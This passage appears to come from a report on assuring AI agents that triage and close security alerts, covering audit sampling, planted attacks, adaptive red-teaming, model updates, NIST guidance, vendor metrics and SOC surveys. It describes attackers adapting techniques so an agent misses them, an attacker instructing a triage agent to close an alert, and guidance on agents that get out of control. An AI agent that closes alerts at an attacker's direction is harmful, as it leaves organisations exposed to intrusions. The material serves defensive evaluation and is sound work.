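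A bigger problem is that a useless agent can pass. In the later NCSA period, real attacks caused about 1 in 12,900 alerts, so a program that closed every alert would have met the limit of 1 in 10,000. If the alerts from the one noisy database break-in are excluded, 30,000 random audits of such a program would have a 97% chance of finding no wrong closures. Audits can reveal that too many closures are wrong, but they cannot show that the agent distinguishes attacks from harmless activity. The centre has to supply some attacks to test that.

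### Planting attacks

A planted attack is a safe imitation that the centre's own testers run on its network, so they know the right verdict. If the agent misses none of 59 planted attacks, its miss rate on attacks of this sort is below 5% with 95% confidence. If the centre decides in advance to allow one miss, it needs 93 planted attacks to support the same conclusion.

An attack counts towards the 59 only if the agent could cause it to be missed. In Canale's first three simulated runs, detection depended on the model's verdict for only 25 of the 127 detected attacks. At that ratio, testers who ran a general mix of attacks would need about 300 detected attacks to get 59 that count. Designing attacks that raise only alerts from the 12 rules is quicker.

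The attacks also have to differ in ways that matter, because running one script 59 times tests only one attack. Testing a separate 5% limit for each of the 12 rules would take 708 attacks, which is probably too many for most centres, so the claim has to be about the rules as a group. The testers should write some of the attacks after all tuning has finished, and the analysts on duty should not know when the attacks will come. Afterwards the centre must remove the planted alerts from any training data, or the agent may learn to recognise the testers.

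### Attackers do not choose at random

The calculation is valid only if the test cases are independent random draws from the cases the agent will meet. Audited alerts do not fully meet this condition, because 1,000 closures from the same nightly scan are closer to one observation than to 1,000. An adaptive attacker changes their attacks to get past the agent, so the test cases no longer represent the cases it will meet.

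Suppose attackers could use any of 50 techniques, and the agent always misses one and always catches the other 49. Its miss rate over randomly chosen attacks is 2%, so the claim of "under 5%" is true. A test with 59 random attacks has a 30% chance of never trying the missed technique. But an attacker who finds that technique can keep using it, and the agent will miss 100% of those attacks.

More attempts at the same attacks do not solve this. If testers try each of seven attacks eight times, and each try builds on the last, the 56 attempts count as only seven independent cases. Even if no attack succeeds, the upper limit on the success rate is still 35%, and it applies only to attackers no better than the testers.

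When adaptive red-teaming finds no weakness, the centre can report only how much effort the testers made. For example, it might report that three testers with a copy of the agent and its instructions worked for ten days and could not make it miss an attack. The centre should set the testers' access and time in advance and record how many alerts their attempts set off, since an attack that succeeds only after 40 attempts that set off alerts is much less worrying than one that works the first time.

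A system also needs to be checked again after it first passes. In June 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology announced a mathematical proof, based on the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems, in support of continuously monitoring and updating the security of AI systems (NIST, 2026).

The deterministic policy is the strongest part of the argument because it does not depend on sampling. But it must not rely on any data an attacker can write. If it identified staff laptops by the name each machine reports, an intruder could give a server a laptop's name and have its alerts closed.

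### Updates and withdrawal

After a model update, the earlier tests are strictly evidence about a different system. Repeating 30,000 audits after every update would be impractical, so the centre can run the same recent alerts through both versions and compare the verdicts. The earlier audits still cover alerts that both versions close. If the new version would close 200 alerts that the old one would not, analysts can investigate all 200. The centre should then repeat the planted attacks, including every attack that any earlier version missed.

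The shortcut works only while the alerts stay much the same. The Hacker News' *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026) reports that AI-related alerts in SOCs rose by 685% between February and June 2026, and that 94.1% of them were noise and 5.8% were genuine risks. An agent tested in February would have received almost eight times as many by June. A changed log format can do similar harm even if the number of alerts stays the same, as Ghifiardi and Rachman found when they moved their models to another organisation.

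Withdrawing the agent sends 1,000 extra alerts a day to the analysts, and reading them at ten minutes each would take 21 people. The centre therefore needs a fallback that it has already tried, such as ranking the alerts by severity and reading as many as it can. A drill should also test whether staff can reopen recent closures and search them for the attack that prompted the withdrawal, which is possible only if the agent saved the evidence behind each verdict.

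The centre also has to decide when to withdraw the agent's permission to close alerts. Suitable triggers include a planted attack that the agent misses, a successful red-team attack, and an intrusion discovered some other way after the agent closed its alerts. If the centre sets these triggers before launch, nobody has to argue about them during an incident.

### What official bodies ask for

The closest official guidance is a draft from NIST. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, list sifting alerts and separating threats from noise among the uses of AI in defence. Several of their recommendations fit the argument above:

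- Run adversarial tests before deployment, and block it if safety or quality drops.
- Keep checking that agents remain effective over time.
- Review the AI's classifications of incidents, and send errors to human analysts early.
- Define in advance what triggers the rollback of an AI component.

These entries contain no acceptable error rate, sample size or trial length. A centre could also follow the advice on incident classifications by reviewing only alerts that became incidents. It would then never check the alerts that were closed, where triage is most dangerous.

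NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* is voluntary and unfinished. In mid-November 2026, its project page still listed its status as reviewing comments. (NIST now writes "SI", for super intelligence, instead of "AI".) The consultancy KPMG (2026) thinks regulators and others could nevertheless come to use the profile as a benchmark for an organisation's diligence. A SOC that ignored it might then have to explain why, even without a legal duty to follow it.

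A red team could use NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning to check which classes of attack its tests have left out, but the taxonomy does not define a pass mark for triage. Vassilev and colleagues published the latest final edition in March 2025, and SecurityWeek reported NIST's warning that no foolproof method of protection existed. A new draft appeared on 9 November 2026, with comments due by 18 December. According to NIST (2026), the draft concentrates on attacks against agents and is meant to give later standards a common language.

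*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), published by the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, contains ten voluntary practices for dealing with agents that get out of control. They include shutting down undesired activity and verifying containment before an agent resumes work. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but may also apply to those that deploy them. The guidance defines a control incident as one in which neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent's action, so a triage agent that closes an alert because an attacker told it to would fall outside the definition.

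All of these documents are advice, and none is legally binding.

### What vendors measure

Vendors tend to advertise speed. In Kohgadai's survey of 250 security leaders and practitioners, 72% of the teams already running AI said it had cut investigation time by at least a quarter. The survey also found that 46% of teams that built their own AI tools had scrapped or replaced them, a result that favours Kohgadai because it sells such tools. Neither figure measures whether alerts were closed correctly, and an agent that closed every alert instantly would also save time.

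Accuracy is more relevant but still insufficient. Rapid7 advertises 99.93% accuracy, which leaves seven wrong decisions in 10,000. If all seven were wrongful closures, the rate of wrongful closures would be at least seven times the imaginary centre's first limit. High agreement with analysts would be no easier to interpret, because analysts also make mistakes.

Sophos has published some of the most useful field figures, which imply that an analyst would have investigated about 30 of every 10,000 alerts that AACT closed, far above the limit of one. However, an alert can be worth investigating without being an attack, and Sophos knows of only two attacks that the system lost. AACT might therefore fail the first part of the centre's claim and pass the second. A buyer should ask the vendor for both numbers and how it looked for lost attacks.

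Some vendors do warn about missed attacks. *AI-led security centres warned over missed threats* (Lagonsin, 2026) summarises an analysis by Secure.com, which recommends reviewing low-severity alerts that the system closed and using red-team exercises to test whether particular attacks would get through. This is good advice, although Secure.com has a product to sell. The company also states that AI detection tools can lose 45% to 50% of their tested accuracy in live use, but this is harder to assess because Lagonsin does not explain which tools or tests the figure refers to.

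Buyers are starting to hear that pilots can disappoint. The headline of Help Net Security's *Gartner* (2026) gives a forecast by the research firm Gartner that 70% of SOCs will pilot AI agents but only 15% will see results. The article is a guide to evaluating such agents, written by a product manager at Prophet Security, which sponsored it.

### What centres do now

Current practice falls far short of a full assurance argument. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) covers 444 people who work in monitoring or security operations. About 79% used AI or machine learning, but only 36% had made it part of a defined workflow. The remaining 43% of respondents used it without one, mostly as individuals and without consistent checks on its output.

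Many centres also could not easily notice a decline in triage quality. Of the about 150 respondents who answered the section on metrics, 70% used the number of incidents handled, the most common measure. If an agent begins to close real attacks, that number may fall, which could look like a quieter month. Crowley concludes that the risk with AI in the SOC is that "no one will know" when it performs badly.

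In the survey, user reports prompted a response in 77% of centres, and evidence from threat hunting did so in 63%. Whenever either reveals a real attack, the centre can check whether the agent had closed an alert about it. This check takes almost no extra work and does not depend on the agent's own judgement, but it misses attacks that nobody discovers.

Crowley gives no error rates for AI triage. The security company Horizon3.ai sponsored a version of the report. In its *2026 SANS Security Operations Center (SOC) Survey*, Swimlane, which sells automation, presents the reported gaps as ones that "AI-powered automation is built to close".

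In a separate SANS survey of 536 professionals, reported by Help Net Security, 63% said AI had significant shortcomings in detecting or responding to threats. Two-thirds said AI guidance had misdirected them at least once in the past year, and 9% said this had happened more than 20 times. These responses suggest that practitioners who rely on AI often notice it going wrong, but they are impressions of many different tools and do not give an error rate for any of them.

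### Unread alerts are missed too

Requiring this much evidence also has a drawback, because a centre keeps its existing queue during months of testing, and in many centres analysts never open a large part of that queue. Fuchs (2026), the SANS paper that gives the ten-minute figure, reports that nearly half of all alerts go uninvestigated in many organisations. Spending ten minutes on each of 4,500 alerts a day would take nearly 94 analysts working without breaks. *The State of AI in the SOC 2025* (2025) summarises a survey of 282 security leaders in which 40% of alerts went unchecked and 61% of teams admitted ignoring alerts that later proved significant.

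These figures deserve some caution because the survey figures are second-hand and a company called TandemTrace sponsored Fuchs's paper, which argues for adopting AI. But the basic point is sound, because an agent only has to be better than the current queue.

The comparison can be made exact. Let $u$ be the share of attack alerts that analysts now leave unread, $m$ the share that the agent would wrongly close, and $d$ the chance that an analyst recognises an attack in an alert they read. Assume that with the agent's help they can read everything it leaves. They now recognise a share $(1-u)d$ of attack alerts, and with the agent they would recognise $(1-m)d$. The agent is an improvement when

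$$(1-m)d>(1-u)d\quad\Rightarrow\quad m<u$$

If analysts leave a random 40% of alerts unread, an agent that wrongly closes 39% of attack alerts is still better than no agent. In practice, analysts usually try to read the most serious alerts first, so the unread alerts probably contain less than 40% of the attack alerts. If they contain 10%, the agent has to miss fewer than 10% to be better than no agent. The imaginary centre's limit of 5% would meet that standard, and insisting on 1% before starting could do more harm than good.

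This is a strong argument for moving faster, but it depends on counting every missed alert equally. Suppose an attack raises five alerts and analysts skip a random 40% of the queue. The chance that they skip all five is about 1%. An agent that misjudges the first alert may misjudge the other four for the same reason, and an attacker can practise until it misjudges all five. A skipped alert also stays open, so an analyst may still return to it.

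A centre with a large backlog can use an agent before it has the evidence to let it close alerts. It can give the agent only the alerts that nobody would have read, and let it escalate the suspicious ones and leave the rest open. If analysts spend a fixed part of each day on these escalations, the centre gives up a known amount of its normal reading and may find attacks that it now misses. It needs to know only whether the escalations are worth more than the reading they replace, and analysts can find that out within weeks by investigating the escalated alerts.
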